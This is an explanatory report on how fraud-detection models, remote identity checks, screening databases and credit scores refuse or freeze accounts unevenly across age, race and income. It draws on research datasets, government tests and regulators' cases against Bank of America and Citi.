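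The gap in flag rates across nine age groups fell from 12.3 to 4.6 percentage points on the training data, but only from 10.0 to 8.6 points on the test data. These rates count correct flags as well as wrongful ones, so part of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in fraud. Even so, a bank could truthfully advertise its model as blind to age and still refuse one age group far more often than another.

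Kamalaruban and colleagues got a similar result when they removed gender from models of simulated card payments. Location is another likely proxy. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) groups customers by continent in a simulation of online card payments and argues that fairness criteria must allow for different fraud rates. If a recent migrant still pays with a foreign card, a model could judge them by the fraud rate of the country where the card was issued, even if the bank holds no data on migration.

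Deleting every input related to a protected attribute isn't realistic, because almost everything on an application form varies somewhat with age, and many of the same inputs help catch fraud.

### Signals that work better for one group

Two groups with the same fraud rate can have very different false positive rates, because the evidence that separates fraudsters from honest people may be better in one group. Pombal and colleagues give the example of thieves who pose as older people but sign up with fake email addresses. A suspicious email address is then a good sign of fraud among applicants who claim to be older, but a poor one among younger applicants.

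Suppose each age group has 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are fraudsters.

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters with a suspicious email address | 80 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Honest people with a suspicious email address | 198 of 9,900 | 792 of 9,900 |
| Chance of fraud with such an address | 29% | 1% |
| Chance of fraud without one | 0.2% | 1% |

A bank that limits itself to flagging 5% of honest applicants can flag 990 of them in this example. A model that uses age group first flags the older people with suspicious addresses, 198 of whom are honest. The remaining older people are almost certainly honest, so the next highest scores belong to younger people, who all get the same score because the model has no data that distinguishes them. The other 792 wrongful flags therefore fall on younger people. Their false positive rate is 8%, compared with 2% for older people, and the bank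 catches only about 8% of the fraud in younger people's names.

Removing age from the model can make matters worse. Suppose the bank instead refuses anyone with at least a 5% chance of being a fraudster. If the model uses age, the bank refuses older people with suspicious addresses and no younger people. Without age, the model gives everyone with a suspicious address the average for both groups, an 8% chance of fraud. The bank then also refuses 792 honest younger people, even though a suspicious address doesn't help predict fraud in their group, and stops eight more frauds.

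Pombal and colleagues created this kind of difference by adding two made-up inputs that separated fraud from honesty clearly in group B but hardly at all in group A. The groups were the same size and had the same fraud rate, yet the models flagged more of A's honest members and also missed more of its fraud. Equalizing the fraud rates could not help because they were already equal, and hiding the group label from the models widened the gap in false positive rates. The researchers describe A as the group with the more adept fraudsters, which means that its honest members were flagged more often because the models had more trouble telling them apart from the fraudsters.

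Fairness also depended on the type of model. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were the fairest when the groups differed in their fraud rates, but the least fair and most erratic when the groups differed in the quality of the signals. A bank that chose a random forest for its good record on fairness could therefore get less fair results than it would with another model.

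An auditor can get a clue to the cause by comparing a model's two kinds of error across groups. If the model flags more of one group's honest members but misses less of its fraud, a higher fraud rate in that group is a likely cause. If the model flags more honest members and also misses more fraud, it probably has poorer evidence about the group, and removing the protected attribute is a risky response. In real data, both causes may be present, and one may hide the other.

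### Small groups and chance

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether being in a minority is enough to cause a gap. They assigned the labels at random, so that the groups differed only in size. Group A made up 50%, 90% or 99% of applicants. On average, the models treated the groups equally. But when one group was very small, the results varied widely between the ten versions of the data, and a model could come out as unfair to either group.

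Some variation of this kind is unavoidable. If a model's true rate of wrongful flags is 5% in every group, a group with 1,000 honest applicants will have 50 wrongful flags on average, but in about one sample in twenty the number will be below 37 or above 63. If the other group is large enough that its measured rate is almost exactly 5%, the ratio of the two groups' rates will fall outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 roughly one time in ten, even though the model is fair. With 100,000 honest applicants in the smaller group, that would almost never happen.

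The same problem affects published results. In *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, the gap between age groups in the share of fraud caught on the test data is 0.57, 0.71 or 0.86, depending on the model. These figures are 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7, rounded, which suggests that one age group contained only about seven frauds. If so, catching or missing one more would change the gap by about 14 percentage points.

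If a few unusual frauds in a small group happen to fall in the training period, a model may learn a pattern that doesn't exist and apply it to honest people for as long as the bank uses the model. An auditor should therefore repeat the test on several months of applications and report a range instead of a single ratio.

The experiment's results are less reassuring for minorities than they may seem, because its groups differed only in size. In a real minority, honest people may have different jobs, names or housing from the majority, and thieves may use different methods. A model trained mostly on the majority has few examples of these differences to learn from.

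### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Banks can't publish their customers' applications, so most outside researchers had been unable to study the problem. Jesus and colleagues responded by releasing synthetic applications. They started with real applications to a large consumer bank, added random noise and put ages and incomes into bands. They then trained 70 generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial records while another tries to tell them from real ones. They used the best one to make six datasets of one million applications each, covering eight months and 30 inputs.

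The base dataset resembles the original applications. The other five, called variants, have deliberate differences between a majority and a minority group. In the base dataset, the majority is people aged up to 50 and the minority is people over 50.

| Dataset | Minority's share | Fraud rate, majority | Fraud rate, minority | Other difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None added |
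| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | None added |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | None added |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Two extra inputs make fraud easier to spot in the majority |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | Fraud rates become equal in the last two months |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | The extra inputs stop helping in the last two months |

On each dataset, Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a popular method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained on the first six months of data and tested on the last two. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones.

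With wrongful flags limited to 5% of honest applicants overall, a ratio of 0.3 implies that these models wrongly flagged about 3% of honest younger applicants and 11% of honest older ones. People over 50 made up less than a quarter of applicants but received about half of the wrongful flags.

Different fraud rates can explain only part of this gap. The fraud rate was 1.8% in the older group and 0.9% in the younger group. If precision and the share of fraud caught were the same for both groups, the older group's false positive rate would be about twice as high, but it was more than three times as high. So either flags on older people were correct less often, or the models caught a larger share of the fraud in their names, or both. This assumes that the ratio between the groups' fraud rates was the same in the two test months as in the whole dataset.

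The variants support the view that the gap has several causes. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the groups have equal fraud rates, though the results also varied more, as expected with a smaller minority. Variant III also has equal fraud rates, but the gap was about as large as on the base dataset. Better signals for the majority apparently widened the gap as much as a doubled fraud rate did.

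In Variant II, the minority has almost five times the majority's fraud rate. The researchers were surprised that the models were no less fair on it than on the base dataset. This is consistent with the identity if flags on the minority became more precise, but Jesus and colleagues don't investigate what happened.

Variants IV and V simulate a change in fraudsters' behaviour after a bank has trained its model. The models caught less fraud on them than on the corresponding variants without such a change, and the drop was much larger on Variant V. The models that did best on the base dataset were not always the best on the variants, and on Variants IV and V several other models combined fairness and fraud detection better. A bank that tests its model for fairness only once, before launch, may therefore be using the wrong model after fraudsters change their behaviour.

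The threefold gap was measured on synthetic applicants and may be larger than the gap among the bank's real ones. The best model that Jesus and colleagues trained and tested on the original data caught 75% of the fraud at the 5% limit, while the best one trained and tested on generated data caught about 55%. When an applicant's other details reveal less, the group's fraud rate has more influence on the score, so a loss of information in the synthetic data could exaggerate the gap between age groups. The generator may also have weakened real links between age and other inputs, which would make the gap look smaller.

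The age cutoff also matters. Jesus and colleagues chose 50 as a compromise that gave a reasonably large older group with about twice the fraud rate of the younger group, and they encourage others to try different definitions.

### Studies since 2025

Researchers have recently used these datasets mostly to test ways of repairing models, such as correcting wrong fraud labels (*GFLC*, 2025), and have added less about why the gaps arise.

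Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair for a few* that the older group had only 1,332 frauds among 900,000 training applications from the base dataset. That group made up 4.3% of applicants and had a fraud rate of 3.5%, compared with 23% and 1.8% in the paper by Jesus and colleagues. Ages in the data come in ten-year bands, so the two teams probably classified people in their fifties differently. If so, moving that one band changes the size of the older group about fivefold, and the gaps in the two papers can't be compared directly.

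Yalcin and colleagues found that a simple model, naive Bayes, flagged older people almost 16 times as often as younger ones when no correction was applied. Those flags include correct ones, so the ratio does not measure wrongful refusals alone. After the researchers rebalanced the training data so that frauds and older people each made up half of it, most models came much closer to flagging the two groups at equal rates.

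This improvement is hard to interpret. For logistic regression, the paper reports 76% accuracy and 77% precision while catching 76% of the fraud. Those figures are possible only if about half the test applications are fraudulent, a far higher share than any bank would see. A separate fairness method, combined with the rebalancing, does seem to have been tested on data with a realistic share of fraud. It flagged older people only 1.18 times as often as younger people, but its accuracy was 72%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 28% of honest applicants. It came close to equality by flagging a large share of people in both groups.

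*Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is broader than most of this research because it tests income and employment status as well as age. It reports almost equal false positive rates on all three, but its numbers are unreliable. For the model it presents as its best, it reports that 4.7% of honest applicants are flagged and 52.6% are cleared, when the two shares must add up to 100%. Many other rows in its results have the same fault, so the paper is not good evidence that fraud models treat poorer applicants fairly.

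### Race, income and migration status

The best evidence so far therefore concerns age, in synthetic data from one bank. The Bank Account Fraud datasets also record income and employment status, but Jesus and colleagues analysed only age, and the data don't include race. Pombal and colleagues used real applications but assigned them to artificial groups, so their experiments show what can cause a gap but not which groups of people face one.

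In *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, Uddin (2026) claims to have tested for racial proxies using a public dataset of 590,540 card transactions. Uddin describes estimating the racial make-up of cardholders' neighbourhoods from billing postcodes and census data, then applying SHAP, a method that divides a model's score into contributions from each input. Uddin compared the average contributions of the ten most influential inputs across demographic groups, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that these inputs were not acting as proxies.

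This test is very weak evidence. It measures how much each input contributes to the scores rather than how often the model flags honest people. An input could make the same average contribution in two groups while pushing far more honest members of one group over the threshold. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the groups are alike. Uddin calls the data "fully anonymized" without explaining how one could match its postcodes to census areas. The community bank that supposedly confirms the method is fictional.

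The recent machine-learning literature seems to contain no study of real fraud scores by race, income or migration status. One may exist elsewhere, and banks or regulators may have run such tests privately. A bank could test for racial differences by estimating applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, then comparing the share of honest people flagged in each group. It would need to find out which of the people it had refused were honest, for example by letting a random sample of flagged applicants prove their identity in a branch.

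## Wrongful refusals and frozen accounts in practice

Outsiders have tested some of the identity checks that applicants go through before a fraud model scores them, but they have not measured how real fraud scores differ by race. The identity checks are easier to study because a tester can recruit volunteers, confirm who they are and count how many the software rejects. For later stages, such as frozen accounts, most of the evidence comes from regulators' investigations of particular banks.

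### A test of five identity checks

The US General Services Administration, which runs the government sign-in service Login.gov, tested whether checking people's identities through their phone cameras would shut out some groups. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it recruited volunteers from across the country to try five commercial products. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the 3,991 people who completed all five.

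Each volunteer used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, repeating this for each product in random order. Volunteers passed only if the software classified the card as genuine, matched the two faces and detected a live person in the selfie. The researchers checked the attempts by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so almost every rejection was an error. They call these wrongful refusals false negatives, because a "positive" in their field is a confirmed identity.

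The paper hides the products behind the names of animals.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range within which every group should fall | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (rejected less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin (rejected more) |
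| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

The researchers compared groups by race, sex, age and skin tone. To allow for chance in the ranges, they resampled the participants at random 1,000 times and each time noted how far the most extreme group strayed from its original rate. They used these results to calculate one margin for each product, which they put on either side of the product's average.

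Marmot and Badger rejected people at similar rates across groups. Hedgehog was even only in the sense that it rejected about half of everyone, which makes it a faulty filter. Dingo shows the clearest gap in wrongful refusals. It rejected more than 21% of the black participants, though all of them were presumably who they said they were. The result for participants with the darkest skin does not independently confirm this gap, since many of them were also counted among the black participants.

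A product can pass this test and still treat groups quite differently. Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another without falling outside its range. The margins are wide because some groups were small, with only 576 people in the darkest of the three skin-tone bands. For that band, Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog also came close to their upper limits. Most of these products may therefore work less well on darker skin, though the four similar results are weaker evidence because they come from the same people using the same phones.

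A product can also fail the test through bad luck. If each of five products has a 5% chance of this, the chance that at least one will fail could be as high as 25%.

The study probably understates the errors because it leaves out volunteers who gave up partway, some of whom may have struggled with the technology. Fatima and colleagues had not yet analysed which step caused each rejection, but poor lighting is one plausible cause of the gap by skin tone. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on face recognition from the US standards agency, lists under-exposed photos of dark-skinned people among the known problems.

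Even Marmot, the best product, would reject about 10,400 of the 99,000 honest applicants in the earlier worked example, more than twice as many as the fraud model flagged. If the two checks made their errors independently, together they would stop about 15% of honest applicants. Some of these people might still get an account, because a bank may let them try again or bring their documents to a branch.

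Banks can't use the results to avoid the worst products because the study doesn't identify which company made which product. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that a GSA privacy document lists TransUnion, Socure and Jumio among the vendors. GSA promised to publish the final study in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, but no final version seems to have appeared. Official interest in the question has also waned. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reported that NIST's final guidelines, which many private organizations follow, left out the drafts' mentions of equity.

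### Later tests by Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps of an identity check separately, then looked at how products for the different steps would perform together. Only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations let genuine people through at least 90% of the time, a DHS official told Nextgov/FCW (*DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy*, 2025). This figure covers every possible combination of good and bad products, so it overstates the problem for a bank that chooses carefully, but it shows how errors accumulate. If three steps each pass 95% of genuine people and their errors are independent, together they pass only about 86%.

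The largest group difference in these tests was by age. "Active" liveness checks usually require the user to do something, such as turn their head. *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that the active checks failed 9% of genuine people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. "Passive" checks, which require no action, were quicker and more consistent, and the median one made no errors. A bank could therefore probably avoid most of this gap by buying a passive check. Two of the passive products also stopped every attempted attack.

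The GSA study found no age group outside the expected range for any product. This result may be due to the products, or to older volunteers dropping out before completing all five checks.

A gap between groups in identity checks matters more if the next model has one too. Suppose a bank put an average active liveness check in front of a fraud model that wrongly flagged about 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of younger ones, the gap that Jesus and colleagues found. If the errors were independent, about 29% of honest older applicants would fail at least one of the two checks, compared with 12% of younger ones. This calculation combines results from a laboratory test with results from artificial applicants, and the two use slightly different age bands, so it only illustrates how two moderate gaps can add up.

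In a second round of DHS tests in 2025, 10 of 16 products met the department's minimum standards for matching a selfie to an identity card. Most products also had low failure rates for every group when extracting the photo from the card, but a couple failed more often for some groups, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

In the same tests, the median product was 11 times as likely to accept impostors who resembled their target demographically as impostors in general. NIST notes that how often algorithms confuse two different people can also vary by age, sex and race, for instance because the training photos included too few people from some group. Members of that group then get less protection from fraud by impostors who look like them.

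The products that check whether an identity card is real did far worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven rejected too many genuine cards by the department's standard. One of them rejected more than 97% of genuine cards but still accepted over 10% of the fakes. The published results aren't broken down by group, so they show that these products are faulty but not whether they reject some groups more often. But the first round found that performance depended on the state that issued the card and the phone the applicant used. People with cheap or old phones may therefore fail more often, though nobody seems to have tested whether failure rates differ by income.

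### Records that don't match

Honest applicants can fail checks against outside records, such as credit files and phone accounts, mainly because the records contradict the details they entered or because there are no records at all.

Records often contradict each other after a change of name, address or phone number. *Common Identity Verification Failures*, a help page from Login.gov, explains that the systems it relies on take from a day to several months to catch up. They update only as people tell their banks, insurers, phone companies and government agencies about the change, and enough of those sources must agree to produce a match. Login.gov can't overrule the outside companies that do the checking. A person who moves every year may therefore spend much of each year with records that don't match, and a woman who has just taken her husband's surname may have the same problem for months.

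*Handling failed verifications*, a guide from Plaid, which sells identity checks, says that recent immigrants and younger people are less likely to have data on file. According to U.S. Digital Response's *Deep dive*, written for agencies that pay unemployment benefits, some vendors judge whether a Social Security number is real by looking for earlier uses of the same number, name and date of birth, for instance in driving or credit records. Neither a newly issued number nor an invented identity has earlier uses, so the check can't easily tell a new immigrant from a fraudster.

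People can fail identity checks when two organizations record their names differently. Suppose María García López appears as "Garcia" in her credit file and "Garcia-Lopez" on her driving licence. Software that requires an exact match will reject her every time, however long she has lived at her address. Looser matching would fix this but also make it easier for a thief to pass as someone with a similar name.

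Moritz and Kennedy (2025), in *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America*, give the most detailed account of how these problems affect poor people. They interviewed 18 people at a large company that sells fraud-detection products, which paid for the research. One interviewee described a client in Fortaleza, Brazil, whose customers were extremely poor. Their names were often misspelled, they rarely used email, and they kept changing the SIM cards in their prepaid phones. The company's identity product could find only 5% of these customers. Another interviewee said the company's data came mostly from richer people, and that the owners of very small businesses were missing from it.

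Staff also admitted that the company's global model raised the risk score of anyone connecting from Brazil, because fraud is more common there, even when the person had used the same connection many times before. Pombal and colleagues produced this effect of a group's fraud rate with invented groups. The interviews are good evidence that it also happens in a commercial product, since employees had little reason to make their own product look bad. But the interviews provide no error rates, so the size of any gap between rich and poor is unknown.

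Surveys of the people affected are less useful. Socure's *America's Digital Ghosts*, published by a vendor of identity checks, covered 2,000 Americans aged 14 to 27 and 500 immigrants. The company's announcement, PR Newswire's *More than 50% of Gen Z and Legal Immigrants Report Difficulties Verifying*, says that more than half had found it difficult to verify their identity online, and that 35% of the young people had no financial footprint or credit history. The second figure is unsurprising, since some of them were only 14. The survey had no comparison group of older or native-born adults, so it can't show that the young and the foreign-born have more difficulty than other people.

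Plaid says that attempted fraud is the most common reason people fail its checks. This may be true for some of its clients, but it is hard to reconcile with the error rates in the GSA study. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, fraud accounts for most failures only if fewer than about 1% of genuine applicants fail. The best product in that study failed more than ten times that share.

It also matters how easily people can get past a failed identity check. Plaid lets its clients override a result they believe is wrong. People applying for US health insurance have had a harder time, according to *Remote Identity Proofing*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank. Applicants whose credit histories were too short to generate identity questions could not pass the check, but they had to attempt it online and then by phone before they could send in documents.

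### Screening databases

An applicant who proves their identity may still be refused because of an earlier account. The best-known account-screening agencies in the United States are ChexSystems and Early Warning Services. ChexSystems generally keeps an entry for five years, though US law allows such agencies to report most negative information for up to seven.

People can ask for a copy of their file and dispute any errors. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. The agency verifies an entry by asking the bank that supplied it. This works well if the bank has confused two customers or recorded the wrong debt, but less well for suspected fraud. If a bank closed an account because of a high fraud score, it may just confirm that it suspected the customer, which is true even if the customer did nothing wrong.

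A shared database also makes a wrongful refusal harder to escape. Someone wrongly flagged by one bank's model can ordinarily try another bank, whose model may make different mistakes. But once the first bank reports its suspicion to the database, other banks may refuse the same person because of the first bank's error.

There seems to be no public breakdown by race or income of the people in these databases. The economists Dennis Campbell, Asís Martínez-Jerez and Peter Tufano used ChexSystems records to study accounts that banks had closed because of overdrafts, and found that closures were more common in US counties with less wealth, less education and more single mothers. This suggests that poorer people are shut out more often, though county data can't prove it about individuals. Most of the unpaid overdrafts were presumably real, so the finding is not evidence of wrongful refusals.

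### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 US states. Many cardholders reported payments or withdrawals they had not made. Until September 2020, the bank could investigate such a claim by comparing the transaction's location with the cardholder's address, reviewing cash machine footage, or contacting the cardholder.

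The number of claims then surged, and the bank replaced these investigations with an automated filter. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, the filter used three indicators, which the findings don't include. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, denied the claim and froze the card. A person who had reported a theft then lost access to the rest of their money, and the frozen account could not receive new benefit payments.

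The bank had some reason to be suspicious. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took up to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, according to Nextgov/FCW. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, many criminals who had obtained benefits then filed false claims to get more. But genuine victims of identity theft were filing claims at the same time, and three simple flags were a poor way to tell them from the criminals. Bank staff wrote in an internal presentation that finding fraud would require a detailed review of accounts, which the volume made "unmanageable".

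The filter operated as follows:

| Period | What happened when the filter flagged a claim |
|---|---|
| From 28 September 2020 | The bank denied the claim and froze the account |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | The bank denied the claim, but by mistake did not freeze the account. It froze most of these accounts around 17 December |
| 18 March to 8 June 2021 | The bank denied the claim and blocked the card, but cardholders could lift the block by proving their identity to the bank |

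The CFPB found that the bank wrongly denied about 188,000 claims in this way. The bank also ran the filter over old claims from California and took back the money for more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid. These figures show the scale of the harm but not the filter's false positive rate or its precision.

Cardholders in California found it extremely difficult to get their accounts unfrozen. Until March 2021, the bank generally sent them to the state's unemployment agency to prove their identity again. The agency had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it resolved 1% of the calls it received. The bank had been meeting often with the agency's officials but did not tell them about the filter beforehand. Some customers never received notice that their account was frozen, and call-centre staff told others that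 the state had ordered the freeze.

People went weeks or months without their benefits. Some fell behind on phone and utility bills or paid late fees and interest on other accounts. The CFPB also lists foreclosures, evictions and repossessed cars among the consequences. These harms are among the best documented from any automated fraud check. The people affected had lost their jobs and could not move their benefits to another bank.

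The case therefore shows that a faulty filter harmed people with little money, but it does not show a gap between groups. The findings have no breakdown by race, age or sex, and the indicators may have wrongly flagged cardholders in every group at the same rate. Even if they did, a filter applied only to unemployment benefits would harm a larger share of any group with higher unemployment, as black and Hispanic Americans had in 2020.

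One rule may have favoured people with better connections. Before March 2021, the bank required people with frozen accounts to go through the state agency. It made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. People in the same situation could therefore have waited very different lengths of time.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. The bank also had to return the money it had wrongly withheld and compensate people for the resulting harm, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The CFPB's order forbids it to deny claims or freeze benefit cards solely because of an automated filter. Cardholders had also sued, and in 2021 a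 judicial panel brought their cases together in a federal court in San Diego. The order also bars the bank from using its $100 million fine to reduce any damages it owes in such cases.

### Citi and Armenian surnames

From at least 2015 to 2021, Citi employees who reviewed applications for store-branded credit cards treated surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan" as a sign of fraud, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023). They were especially suspicious of applicants in or near Glendale, California, which has a large Armenian community. They expected people with these surnames to run up large debts and then leave the country or otherwise fail to pay, which the industry calls "busting out". Some employees called the applicants "Armenian bad guys".

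This was plainly disparate treatment. The employees used the names and addresses to identify Armenians, then refused them, asked them for more proof, blocked their accounts or passed them to the fraud department. Staff who failed to spot and refuse an Armenian applicant risked a worse performance rating and lower pay. Supervisors and trainers told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

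Some employees did so anyway. In 2016 one employee who had declined an applicant for "possible credit abuse/YAN" asked a colleague for reasons to put on record. In 2018 another asked managers for advice, since the bank could not tell customers that it had refused them for living in Glendale. Applicants who received false reasons could not know that their surname had counted against them, so they had no reason to complain about discrimination.

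The CFPB also analysed the bank's data and found that, among applications employees reviewed by hand, Citi refused those from people with the targeted surnames more often than similar applications from others, by a margin too large to be due to chance. This shows that Citi refused the group more often because of its origin. It doesn't show how many of the refused applicants were honest or would have repaid, though people refused because of their surname had little opportunity to show either. The CFPB also didn't measure whether the refusals left anyone poorer.

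Citi said in 2023 that a few employees had broken its rules while trying to stop a well-documented Armenian fraud ring in California, and it apologized to the applicants. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that supervisors taught the practice and punished staff who didn't follow it. It would also be a poor defence if true, because the vast majority of people with Armenian names have nothing to do with the ring, even if the ring raises the fraud rate among applications with those names.

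A fraud model that uses postcodes could penalize everyone in Glendale without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no messages between colleagues. The Citi case suggests what auditors should look for, though it does not prove that any model penalizes people this way. It also suggests that auditors should check the decisions people make after a model refers a case to them.

Citi paid a penalty of $24.5 million and about $1.4 million to the people affected, and the order was to run until 2028. The CFPB ended it three years early, in October 2025. Its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) states that Citi had fulfilled "certain obligations", including the payments, and had taken steps to prevent further violations. It also waives any alleged failure to comply with the rest of the consent order.

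In April 2026 eight members of Congress objected to the agency's decision in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They called the decision an abdication of duty and asked which obligations Citi had not fulfilled, how many victims had been paid, and whether the White House had been involved. They also asked what Citi had changed in its algorithmic screening for names associated with particular ethnicities. The decision left in place the 2023 findings about what Citi's employees had done, so the dispute is only about whether Citi still needed supervision.

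### Matches with sanctions lists

Banks must also watch for money laundering and check customers against lists of people under sanctions, such as suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Very few customers are on these lists, so almost any match based on a name alone will be a mistake. These mistakes affect people whose names resemble the listed ones, and in the United States the listed names are mostly foreign.

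The best-documented example is an alert that the credit bureau TransUnion sold to lenders, which compared only first and last names with the US sanctions list. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after his credit report labelled him a potential match. His lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court as *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, and the court held that only those people had suffered a concrete harm from the alerts. Comparing dates of birth as well would have ruled out many of the false matches at little cost. The case clearly shows that the filter was faulty. It also strongly suggests that the rate of false matches differed by national origin, though the court did not measure this.

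Loose name matching has also hurt people outside banking. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes elderly and disabled Americans who lost government benefits because of errors in a data broker's reports. It criticizes name-only matching, which it argues harms immigrants and people of colour most.

Little is known about how often banks close accounts because of such matches, or whose accounts they close. US banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have been reported to the authorities as suspicious, so a person who loses an account this way may never learn why. Laws against discrimination in lending also give weaker protection to someone who only wants a deposit account.

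## Why credit scores are less accurate for some groups

An applicant who passes the identity and fraud checks still needs a high enough credit score, which depends mainly on how they handled earlier debts. In the United States, lenders report their customers' loans to three credit bureaus, and companies such as FICO and VantageScore turn these records into scores, typically from 300 to 850. The scores rank people by their risk of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years.

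Credit scoring companies keep their exact formulas secret but must disclose the most important factors. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) lists the published weights. Payment history accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the variety of accounts for 10% each.

All five factors depend mostly on having borrowed. A 23-year-old who has always paid the rent on time may have no record of it in their credit file, and an immigrant's record of repaying loans abroad usually doesn't count. A thin file also makes a score noisier, meaning that people with the same score differ more in their true risk. If someone's only account is a card opened last year, one missed payment could be a sign of trouble or just a forgotten bill, and the file contains little else to help distinguish the two. Twenty years of payments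 on a dozen accounts would make it much easier to tell.

### People without a usable record

*Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) gives the latest official US figures, which are for December 2020, and revises those for 2010.

| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
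| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The original data left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Correcting this mostly reclassified people from having no credit record to having one that a common scoring model could not score. This makes little difference to a loan applicant, who lacks a score either way. In 2020, about 32 million adults had either no credit record or one that the model could not score.

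Kambara and Luce give no breakdown by race, age or income. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data on more than 25 million people. It found that 91% of people had a credit file by age 30, including 94% of black people and 93% of people from the poorest fifth of families. Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white 30-year-olds. The sample excludes anyone who missed both the 2000 and 2010 censuses, so it leaves out most recent immigrants, who are among the people most likely to have no file.

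Most longer-term residents of every race thus have a credit file. The larger differences are in what the files contain.

### Noise and average risk

A credit model can lead a lender to refuse one group more often either because the group's members repay less often on average or because the model is worse at separating that group's good borrowers from its bad ones.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 1,000 people from each of three groups apply. The model sorts everyone into high and low scorers, and its scores are calibrated.

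| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| High scorers (share who would repay) | 750 (96%) | 500 (92%) | 500 (96%) |
| Low scorers (share who would repay) | 250 (32%) | 500 (68%) | 500 (32%) |
| Approved | 750 | 500 | 500 |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 | 340 | 160 |

Groups A and B repay equally often, but the lender refuses more than four times as many good borrowers in B because B's scores are noisier. The borrowers it approves in B also default more often, at a rate of 8% compared with 4% in A.

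Group C's scores are as informative as A's, but fewer of its members would repay. B and C have the same approval rate, but about two-thirds of the people refused in B would have repaid, compared with about one-third in C. Scores as informative as A's would raise B's approvals to 750 but leave C's unchanged.

A real difference in average repayment may still result from past disadvantage. Caro and colleagues point out that racial minorities in the United States often have lower wages, less wealth and less financial help from their families, and that redlining left lasting differences in wealth. An accurate score would reflect these disadvantages even though it did not cause them.

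Noise can also increase approvals. If the lender accepted anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying, it would approve everyone in group B, including 200 people who would default. Better information would then cut B's approvals from 1,000 to 750.

### Noisier scores for mortgage applicants

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the difference in accuracy among US mortgage applicants. They linked 2009 to 2017 credit records of 50 million people to property records and marketing data. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, combined all minorities into one category, and classed the lowest-earning quarter of applicants as low-income.

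Because refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after they applied. More than 90% had another loan on file. Among approved applicants, default on these other loans was closely related to mortgage default, although people may keep paying their mortgage while falling behind on a card.

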